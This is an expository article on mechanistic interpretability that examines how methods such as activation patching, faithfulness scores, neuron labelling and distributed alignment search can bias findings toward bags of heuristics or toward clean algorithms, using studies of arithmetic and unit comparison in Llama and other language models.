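# How interpretability methods bias findings toward heuristics or toward clean algorithms

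## What counts as a heuristic or an algorithm, and how researchers look for either

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. A network learns millions or billions of numerical weights from data, and nobody writes down the procedure they carry out. Researchers try to recover that procedure by examining and altering the network's internal activity. Sometimes they report an algorithm, meaning a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer across a whole class of inputs. Other times they report a bag of heuristics, meaning many simple cues, added together in no particular order, that each help predict the right answer without fully implementing the correct rule.

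Researchers can report a heuristic or an algorithm for the same task, as in the dispute over how the Llama language models add. Some researchers also define the field in a way that favors algorithms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms", a definition that doesn't obviously cover networks without such algorithms.

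### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or numbers. (In Llama 3 8B, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token.) Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a representation of the token and changes as it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP, or feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each with an input weight vector and an output weight vector. Roughly, the better the stream matches a neuron's input vector, the more of its output vector the neuron adds to the stream. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position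 into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Because these components add to the stream and never overwrite it, its state after layer ℓ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (in slightly fuller notation) as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the starting vector. This is what makes transformers convenient to study, since a researcher can ask how much each part contributed. It also leaves a good deal of freedom. Each MLP's output is itself a sum over neurons, and a researcher can equally well rewrite that output as a sum of other directions that match no single neuron. The arithmetic comes out right either way.

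### The tools

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average and checks how the model's performance suffers. Activation patching is a more specific test, in which the researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces a component's activation with its activation from another prompt. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" while inserting activations from prompts such as "21 + 17 =". If swapping one component's activation makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, that component carries information the answer depends on. They repeated this for every MLP layer and attention head at every position.

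A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the correct result out of 1,000 possible answers, and the probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

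With enough patching, researchers can propose a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they say carries out one task. They then test it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

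Here m is a measure of performance, N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose m is the margin by which the right answer's logit beats a wrong one's, and it is 5 for the full network, 4 for the circuit and 1 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4, on a scale where 0 means the circuit recovers none of the performance lost to ablation and 1 means it matches the full network. Nikankin and colleagues used a slightly different m and found that their arithmetic circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations.

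A circuit's faithfulness score depends on choices the researchers make. Mueller and colleagues point out that the second prompt, which supplies the replacement activations, largely defines the task. In a much-studied test, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second prompt swaps a name for a random one, the search will find a circuit for preferring Mary to a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary". They also found that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes, sometimes in the same paper. One is to find the components that help with a task, and the other is to find every component with a strong effect, including those that push towards the wrong answer. They suggest the second for anyone who wants the full algorithm. A search that keeps only the helpful components is likely to make the network's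 computation look tidier than it is.

The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the ablated components were suppressing the right answer, the circuit alone will outperform the full network. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem with closely related ratios, and add that a denominator near zero can make the value very large.

There is also evidence that choosing circuits by faithfulness can lead to the wrong choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same search method. In some pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on held-out prompts. Among those pairs, in one setting where zeros replaced the ablated activations, the more faithful circuit did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. This average leaves out the pairs that were ranked correctly, so it doesn't measure how often choosing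 by faithfulness leads to the worse circuit.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study directions in the activations instead. To find them, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call each direction a feature and usually label it by the inputs that activate it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. This combination can spread one quantity over several features.

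### Two ways to draw the line

One way to tell an algorithm from a bag of heuristics is by description length, which is the length of the shortest rule that covers all the inputs. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, contrasts "a crisp algorithm with a short description length" with many local rules whose results are combined. The report favours the local rules but acknowledges that it cannot rule out a succinct algorithm alongside them.

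Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives the idea an exact form. A program P admits a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

where f is a function that grows more slowly than its argument, f(n) = o(n). As programs get bigger, in other words, the description has to become a vanishing fraction of the program. A printout of all of a network's weights specifies the computation completely and still fails this test, which seems right, since nobody would learn much from reading it. Seiller then uses a standard counting argument to show that the proportion of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows: there are too few short descriptions to go round. This is a fact about programs in general. Training does not pick weights at random, so the theorem gives no estimate for trained networks, but it does remove any presumption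 that a tidy algorithm must be in there somewhere.

The other criterion is generalisation, or whether the procedure still works outside the range of inputs it was trained on. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, ask whether language models learn robust, generalisable algorithms or memorise their training data. One clear success is on the streaming parity task, in which a network reads bits one at a time and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) trained only on short sequences can handle much longer ones, in tests up to length 10,000. Interpolation cannot account for this, because a sequence of that length does not lie between any of the training examples. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) cites a failure from Klindt (2023),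 in which models that learned to add real numbers fitted the training range but neither recovered exact addition nor extrapolated.

Models with short descriptions tend to generalise well. Minimum description length ranks models by the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model, so memorising the data increases the first term. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on a network's description length implies a limit on its generalisation error. On two standard image-classification datasets, a proxy for description length computed from the training run had correlations above 0.9 with the generalisation gap. But such guarantees cover only new examples from the same source as the training data, so a short rule can hold throughout that source and still fail just outside it.

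Description length and generalisation can lead to opposite classifications of the same network. Suppose the task is to say which of two lengths is larger, where each may be in millimetres, centimetres, metres or kilometres. One network trains only on pairs that share a unit, and learns to pick the larger number. This rule is very short and never fails in training, but it gives the wrong answer for 110 cm and 1.2 m. Another network stores sixteen separate rules, one for each ordered pair of units, each with its own factor for scaling one number before comparing. The list is much longer than necessary, but it gives the right answer on every input. By description length, the first network has the algorithm and the second has a bag of rules, but generalisation reverses these labels. The sixteen rules do all follow from a single instruction, to convert both lengths to metres, so description length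 itself depends on whether one describes the stored parts or the function they jointly compute.

Real language models face this task too. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied it and gave a formal definition of a heuristic along the way. Let g be the correct comparison rule, and let f be a rule based on simple, interpretable cues. Then f is a heuristic if there is at least one pair of quantities (q₁, q₂) for which

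f(q₁, q₂) ≠ g(q₁, q₂)

This is the generalisation criterion, applied to all possible inputs. It is strict because one wrong answer makes a rule a heuristic, whether the rule fails once in a million cases or half the time. In their account, a bag of heuristics is a weighted sum of such cues that predicts which answer the model prefers.

Their correct rule is itself a sum. Write r for the number and s for the size of the unit, and take the sign of

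(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm against 1.2 m, in base 10, the first bracket is about 1.96 and the second is −2, so the total is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer. Each bracket is a heuristic, because comparing only the numbers or only the units sometimes gives the wrong answer. Adding the two with equal weights gives exactly the correct rule. So finding that a network adds heuristics does not by itself show that their sum is a heuristic.

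### Two directions of bias

A researcher may conclude that a network uses heuristics or that it uses an algorithm. We can test how much that conclusion depends on the network itself by keeping the network fixed, varying the method, the task and the choice of what to publish, and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

Two descriptions of one network can both be true when they differ in level of detail. Seiller's example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly takes remainders. A program that finds each remainder by repeated subtraction implements both the general method and a more detailed version of it. Descriptions compete when they predict different answers, or different effects from the same intervention.

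A method can bias a finding toward heuristics by splitting one computation into pieces. For example, a network might compare lengths exactly, with one neuron carrying the difference between the numbers and another carrying the difference between the units. A researcher who studies each neuron separately finds that the first favours the larger number and the second favours the larger unit. Each fits the formal definition of a heuristic, so the researcher reports that the network relies on two heuristics. Both observations are correct, but the researcher has missed that the network adds the two differences together. This mistake is easier to make when the computation is split into smaller pieces. In the forum post *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a defender of the heuristic view concedes that basically anything breaks down into heuristics if the bag can be arbitrarily large. The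 same writer expects simple heuristics to be over-represented in the evidence because they are easier to recover than complex structure.

A method can bias a finding toward a clean algorithm by dropping what does not fit. Suppose a network compares lengths using only which number is larger and which unit is larger, and not by how much. It has to give the same answer to 110 cm against 1.2 m as to 130 cm against 1.2 m, so it gets one of them wrong. A researcher who tests it only on lengths that are far apart, or who sets aside the prompts it gets wrong, may find that every answer matches the correct rule and report that the network converts units. Setting aside wrong answers is ordinary practice, and it does not decide the outcome by itself. Nikankin and colleagues did it to reduce noise when they searched for their arithmetic circuit, and they still found heuristics. A method can also leave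 out parts of the network. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and whatever does not fit a clean algorithm may well be in the rest.

Whether a model uses an algorithm or a heuristic affects how we should expect it to handle unfamiliar inputs. A model that converts units should cope with combinations of numbers and units it has never seen, while one that adds up coarse cues should make systematic errors wherever the cues conflict, even if it does well elsewhere. The difference matters particularly for safety work, because according to Barez and colleagues, one of the main reasons to look inside a model is to get guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs.

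The choice of test inputs can make a heuristic and an algorithm look almost alike. For metric lengths in the model Qwen3-4B-Base, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. Across all their examples, a predictor that used the exact number and unit differences explained 71 per cent of the variance, and one that used only the signs of those differences explained 82 per cent. On close comparisons, where the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the figures were 6 per cent and 76 per cent, which is good evidence that the model uses coarse cues. In an intervention experiment, they also replaced the parts of the model's activations that they had matched to the number difference and the unit difference, and the output tended to change as predicted. But the prediction came from adding the two exact differences, which is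 the correct rule, so the experiment provides evidence about which quantities the model uses and much less about whether it combines them exactly or crudely.

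## Addition in Llama, studied one neuron at a time

Nikankin and colleagues proposed in October 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, rather than by following a general procedure or memorising the answers. On their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and many of them slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit their pattern. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because enough of these small increases add up on it.

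The study used four models with no further training on arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt applied one of the four basic operations to two operands from 0 to 300, and the answer had to be a single token. Llama 3 8B got 97 per cent of the additions right, while Pythia got 30 per cent and GPT-J 23 per cent. Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, and those for the other three models are similar.

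### From layers to neurons

The team scored the effect of each activation patch as

E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the answer to the original prompt, r′ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the replacement activation, and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of r from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of r′ from 0.01 to 0.03. The terms in the bracket are 2 and 1, so E is 1.5. Because the terms are ratios, a tiny change in the probability of a very unlikely answer can have a large effect on E, but the team found the same leading components when they used logits instead of probabilities.

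In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads had much effect. Three of them are used for all four arithmetic operations, and each copies information from one earlier token (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the final position. By then the first MLP layer has added numerical details to each number's vector. One of its neurons activates for numbers that end in 8, for example, and another for numbers above 100. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer.

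This whole circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Because the circuit kept every MLP layer intact, the score supports the choice of attention heads but is not evidence about single neurons. Nikankin and colleagues tested the neurons separately. They patched each neuron alone, then kept the 200 with the largest effects in each of 16 layers (about 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons). Faithfulness stayed high when they replaced the other neurons' activations in those layers with their averages. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the team treated the four operations as four circuits.

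The stripped-down model can have high faithfulness and still get sums wrong, because performance is measured as the right answer's logit divided by the largest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 19.6 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.98, but the model gives the wrong answer.

### Matching neurons to heuristics

For each important neuron, the team plotted its activation on a grid, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the grids showed stripes, bands or blocks. From these they drew up five types of heuristic by eye:

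- a number falls within a range
- a number leaves a certain remainder when divided by n
- a number's digits match a pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place
- the two operands are equal
- the answer is one of a few unrelated values (for division only)

The first three types of heuristic can apply to an operand or to the answer. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. The team calls this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic responds to a single operand, and its output vector often supplies information for later layers rather than favouring particular answers.

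An automatic procedure then compared every neuron with every candidate heuristic:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands.
2. If the heuristic is direct, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer for that pair.
3. List all the prompts that fit the heuristic, and call their number k.
4. Take the k prompts with the highest values for the neuron, and find what share of them are on the list. If the share reaches 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

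A neuron can get several labels. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons got at least one.

The threshold of 0.6 is much easier to reach for some labels than for others. A neuron with no pattern would score about 0.1 against "the first operand ends in 8", because a tenth of the prompts fit, but about 0.5 against "the first operand is even". There are also many labels to try. The remainder type alone allows 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number. A neuron that responds only to sums ending in 5 already scores about 0.56 against "the sum is a multiple of 5", so a slight response to sums ending in 0 would also give it that label. The team chose the threshold by estimating false matches and misses by hand. The 91 per cent is best read as the share of neurons that roughly fit at least one label on the list.

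### What happens when the heuristics are gone

Nikankin and colleagues ran two knockout experiments to test whether the labels correspond to anything the model uses. In the first, they set every neuron with a given label to zero and re-tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the label and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and it generally fell less on the others. They attribute the incomplete drop to neurons that miss some of the prompts their label covers, and to other heuristics that apply to the same prompt. In the second experiment, they used each prompt's operands and true answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply.

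So the labels do identify neurons that matter for the prompts in question. But an exact procedure could also pass both tests. For example, a model could narrow the sum to a window of ten consecutive numbers and separately find the sum's last digit. Exactly one number in any such window has that last digit, so the two results together always determine the answer. Removing the neurons for "ends in 8" would cause errors on sums like 158 but not on sums like 157, as in the experiments.

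The failures should be more informative, since a bag of heuristics should fail where too few heuristics apply. The team compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected to find fewer matching neurons on the wrong ones but found more. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher on the prompts the model got right. They concluded that the model fails because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly. That may be true, but almost any mechanism that ends by raising the right answer's logit would raise it less when it fails.

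The evidence for heuristics is stronger in the comparison of quantities with units, where Sasaki and colleagues could predict the model's errors. They sorted pairs of metric lengths on a grid by the difference in number and the difference in unit, and the errors clustered along the diagonal where the two differences cancel. Their conclusion did not depend on dividing the model into neurons, and their explanation relied mainly on two cues, compared with thousands of labelled neurons in the arithmetic study.

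Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether a different mechanism might have done the arithmetic earlier in training. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic by their standard, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at each stage they accounted for an average of 79 per cent of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. This makes a different earlier mechanism unlikely in Pythia. But Pythia never became good at arithmetic. Its final accuracy was 4 per cent on subtraction, and its 75 per cent on division is due in large part to half the answers being 0. Its training history therefore can't show whether a model that reaches 97 per cent on addition replaces its heuristics with something better during training.

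### Choices that could favour a fragmented picture

The team raises one of these choices itself, writing that "we often impose human abstractions onto models". It defined its types of heuristic by what people could recognise, and it suggests looking for a method that finds the categories without human judgement. It also notes that models that read numbers one digit at a time might give different results, because the methods people use for addition depend on separating the digits.

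Labelling neurons by eye can produce more labels than necessary, as one neuron in layer 31 shows. The ten numbers that its output vector promotes most include 164, 363, 63 and 963, and all ten end in 63 or 64. The procedure gave the neuron two labels, "6 in the tens place" and "ends in 64", but one description would cover both: it promotes numbers whose last two digits are near 63 or 64. That description, which the list of types did not include, treats numbers as points on a circle of length 100, which is close to how the rival account uses Fourier features.

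Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since checked the remainder labels. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they searched for addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using operands from 0 to 99. They gave each neuron an attribution score on each prompt, which estimates the neuron's contribution to the output by multiplying its activation by a gradient. They then measured how often a random prompt with a given remainder scored higher than a random prompt without it. For a neuron unrelated to the remainder, this frequency would be 0.5. For every possible last digit, they found at least one neuron at 0.9 or above, or at 0.1 or below. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, every neuron stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Besides the last-digit neurons, they found one neuron that clearly separated odd sums from even ones and one that clearly separated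 multiples of 5 from other sums.

These are the remainders that the last decimal digit determines, a much simpler set than the original divisors from 2 to 9 plus 11, 13 and 15. The two studies differ in model version, operand range and scoring, and some of the stranger labels may well be right. For example, in the original study, the ten top answers for a subtraction neuron labeled "the answer is a multiple of 8" are all multiples of 16. But at least for addition, the neurons are probably less varied than their labels. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the tens digit, with noisier patterns, and suspect that these neurons track the approximate size of the sum. The exact procedure imagined above combines a last digit with an approximate size, and it would work only if the size estimate were precise enough.

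Ranking neurons by their separate effects also risks missing a whole group of neurons that can substitute for one another. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the normal ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when they removed any one of the six, but rose to 4.56 when they removed all six, a pattern they call "redundant voting".

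This risk looks limited for arithmetic, because Nikankin and colleagues tested their top neurons together and found that these were enough for high faithfulness. But they ranked and labeled each neuron separately, with no step that would detect neurons working in sequence. Their description of the heuristics as an unordered combination therefore partly reflects what they measured. Their own distinction between direct and indirect heuristics suggests at least two stages, since the indirect ones prepare information for later layers.

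The narrow range of operands also limits the study. The team stopped at 300 for efficiency, so no sum exceeded 600, although Llama 3 has single tokens for answers up to 1,000. Sums between 600 and 1,000 could have tested whether each neuron's pattern continues. A neuron whose activation rises and falls slowly as an operand grows will show only one hump between 0 and 300, and the procedure will classify it as a range.

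Keeping only the prompts that the model answered correctly probably biases the findings the other way, towards a clean algorithm. For addition, this filter removes about 3 per cent of prompts for Llama 3 8B, which is too few to matter much, but 70 per cent for Pythia.

### The case for neurons

Neurons can still be a good unit of study. Arora and colleagues point out that an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets neurons apart from arbitrary directions. They tested neuron circuits on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, which earlier comparisons had used to represent neurons. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness,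 and circuits of SAE features needed about as many parts. Neurons also reproduce the model exactly, while an SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained.

Studying individual neurons can also lead researchers to a clean algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics. In the same paper, the team traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and reported an orderly chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Changing the strength of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. But the chain looks neat partly because the team picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions from the 257 that the automatic search returned.

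A neuron's apparent role also depends on the prompts. One neuron separates sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on the scale above, but its automatic description, based on ordinary text, concerns the word "and" before lists. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, a paper on computer vision, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) warn that a single unit can respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns, which undermines explanations that give it one role. A label based on arithmetic prompts may be accurate for arithmetic but reveal little about what the neuron does on other text.

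Within arithmetic, the neurons do seem to keep their role when the wording changes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They ranked neurons separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. In Llama 3 8B, removing these shared neurons from the later layers destroyed the model's ability to do the calculations. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 of the top-ranked neurons per layer preserved nearly all of that ability, provided attention and the earlier layers stayed intact.

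They then took calculations that the model got right in code or words but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The formats share a final stage, but it is less clear how that stage gets its answer, because the copied activations came from a run with the same operands and could already have contained the result.

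The heuristic labels were less stable across formats than the neurons were. Naganna and colleagues applied the original matching procedure in each format, and on average only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons got exactly the same types of label in all three. Partial agreement was much higher, and well above chance. For addition in symbols, labels about the answer outnumbered labels about the operands by more than three to one. The matching procedure could account for some of that imbalance, because it multiplies by an output score that depends only on the answer. But if a neuron's activation follows the sum, either the neuron or something before it has combined the two operands, and a label such as "the sum is between 150 and 180" doesn't explain how.

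Shilov and colleagues extended the search beyond chosen tasks by running ten million prompts, mostly web text, encyclopedia articles and mathematical writing, through Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt they used gradients to estimate which neurons most affected the prediction, and they grouped neurons that kept appearing together. A group counted as explaining a prompt if removing it changed the prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed the prediction little. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts. In a smaller comparison the figure was 9.9 per cent, against 2.9 per cent for shuffled groups. So small groups of neurons are real units for some behaviours, but the search found none for about nine prompts in ten. It may have missed some groups because it favours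 frequent behaviours and looks only at the final position.

One of the groups, eight neurons across two layers, handles addition, including in ordinary prose. After a phrase about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicts "three", but without the group it predicts "four". The group's size can't be compared directly with the figure of 200 per layer, because the other layers stay intact in this test. To check their gradient scores, Shilov and colleagues also looked for 28 addition neurons that other researchers had found in layer 18 by starting from directions shared across neurons. Seventeen of them were among the 40 highest-scoring neurons for addition prompts. The other 11 ranked lower, so a researcher who studied only the top 40 would have missed them.

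## Addition in Llama, studied as angles shared across neurons

The 28 addition neurons that Shilov and colleagues used as a check came from another study. Its researchers first looked for a subspace (a small set of directions in the residual stream) that carries the sum, and then looked for the neurons that write to it. They found that numbers are stored as angles, and that neurons that could look like narrow rules fit together as parts of a number system.

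### Numbers as angles

A Fourier feature with period T places the number n on a circle, at an angle of 360° × n/T, and stores the angle as two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). When T is 10, the numbers 8, 18 and 28 fall on the same point, so the angle gives the last digit but not the size. When T is 100, 18 and 28 are 36° apart. A few circles can therefore represent both the last digit and the approximate size.

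Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such features in GPT-2-XL, an older model they had fine-tuned on addition to 99.7 per cent accuracy on new sums. They turned each layer's output into scores for the possible answers and split the scores into waves. Among the faster waves, those with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. Filtering the slow waves (periods above about 10) out of every attention and MLP block cut accuracy to 6 per cent, and filtering out the fast ones cut it to 27 per cent. When they removed slow waves from the MLPs alone, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. When they removed fast waves from attention alone, the errors were smaller than 6.

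These experiments intervene on the model, but that model had special training. For GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no such training, the evidence was that similar waves appear in the outputs and that most errors are multiples of 10.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, also without special training. They modelled each number's vector as a helix, with one coordinate that grows with the number and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They proposed that the models add by the Clock procedure, which other researchers first found in small networks. In this procedure, the model adds the two numbers' angles on each circle to get the angle for the sum.

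Interventions support the helix account. When the pair replaced the first number's vector in GPT-J with one computed from their nine-term formula, the right answer's logit rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real vector and 3.1 for a polynomial with as many terms. A formula based on the sum also worked well at the final position. But they could not isolate the step that turns two angles into a third, the core of the Clock procedure, so they inferred it from how well periodic formulas fit the components on either side. The formula for the sum worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and they thought this model likely uses a modified procedure.

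They also relied on prior expectations when choosing periods, including 100 partly because people count in tens. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, although later patching tests supported it.

### Finding a sum inside a question about months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They also tested weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. With offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, so an obvious guess was that the model turns August halfway round the circle to reach February, which would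 be addition modulo 12.

Their main tool was distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a vector and learns which part to replace. The researcher first writes down a small causal model, A, of how the answer might come about. Here it has three variables: the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. DAS then looks for a subspace that holds one of them. Let h_o be the network's vector on an original prompt and h_c its vector on a second prompt. The patched vector is

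h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The part of h_o inside the subspace gives way to the matching part of h_c, and everything else stays as it was. Training adjusts R, while the network N stays frozen, to minimise

CrossEntropy( N(o) with the subspace set from c, A(o) with the variable V set from c )

Patching the subspace should change the network's answer just as changing V changes the causal model's answer. Suppose V is the starting month, the original prompt asks for two months after April, and the second prompt asks for six months after October. A successful patch makes the network answer December, two months after October.

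The team trained DAS separately for each task and variable on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others. Patching at the final position just before the MLP in layer 18 had the predicted effect in 93 per cent of test pairs for the starting month and 98 per cent for the offset. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but patching the resulting month now worked in 85 per cent of pairs. So this MLP performs much of the computation that combines the starting month and the offset. The subspaces for months had only 8 dimensions, out of 4,096 in the residual stream.

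The results for plain addition were less clear. The team could patch the sum after layer 18 with 97 per cent success, but the two operands before it with only 62 and 64 per cent. DAS also searches for directions that make the network behave as the hypothesis predicts, so a good score on one task comes partly from the search.

Patching between tasks gave better evidence, because training had never rewarded it. The team took the model's state on a prompt like "6 + 8 =" and inserted the part that lay in the combined subspaces into the model's state on a month question. If the model adds first and finds the month afterwards, it should answer February, since 14 is two more than 12. The patched model gave the expected month about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, patching succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time.

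They then patched in the other direction. When they inserted the state from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Patches of this kind matched the prediction in more than 60 per cent of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both mean March. Rotation modulo 12 would treat 3 and 15 as the same point, so the model cannot have been adding that way. It also got every month question right when the sum was 12 or less but only 55 per cent right when the answer fell in a new year, a difference that rotation would not produce. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch still revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions.

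The team did find the circle of months at the position of the starting month, but at the final position they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. How the model gets from the sum, 14, to February remains unexplained.

For weekdays, the team had to count Monday as 5 to make sense of the patching results, but the next experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this inconsistency messy and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. Choosing a numbering after seeing which one works makes the weekday results look more orderly than they are.

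### Six circles and 28 neurons

To find out how the model stores the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained two linear probes on plain addition for every period up to 150, one for the sine and one for the cosine. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. The signal at longer periods was strong but more diffuse, and the team chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit a base-10 system.

They then used the probes to steer the model. For "four months after March" the sum is 7, so setting the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering worked on average, even for months, weekdays and hours, which the probes had not been trained on. But the team had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, and steering still largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". If the later layers got the answer only from these angles, a signal of normal strength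 should have been enough, so they probably also receive other information about the answer.

The neurons came last. For each neuron in layer 18 with output vector d, the team computed

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

which is the share of the vector's length that lies in the subspace for the sum. Choosing a cut-off of 0.4 by eye, they got 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. With one exception, which the team ignored, the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours were all among these 28. Removing them, or removing every other neuron in layer 18, had these effects on accuracy (in per cent, with offsets of up to one cycle):

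| Task | Full model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |

All the other layers stayed intact, so the 28 neurons are not enough to add by themselves. Without them, the model still does much better than chance, which suggests some of the addition happens elsewhere.

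The 28 neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. The activation of a neuron in the period-5 group rises and falls every five steps as the sum increases, and the neuron's output vector lies mostly in the plane of the period-5 circle. Within a group, the neurons' output vectors add up to a vector that points at roughly the correct angle.

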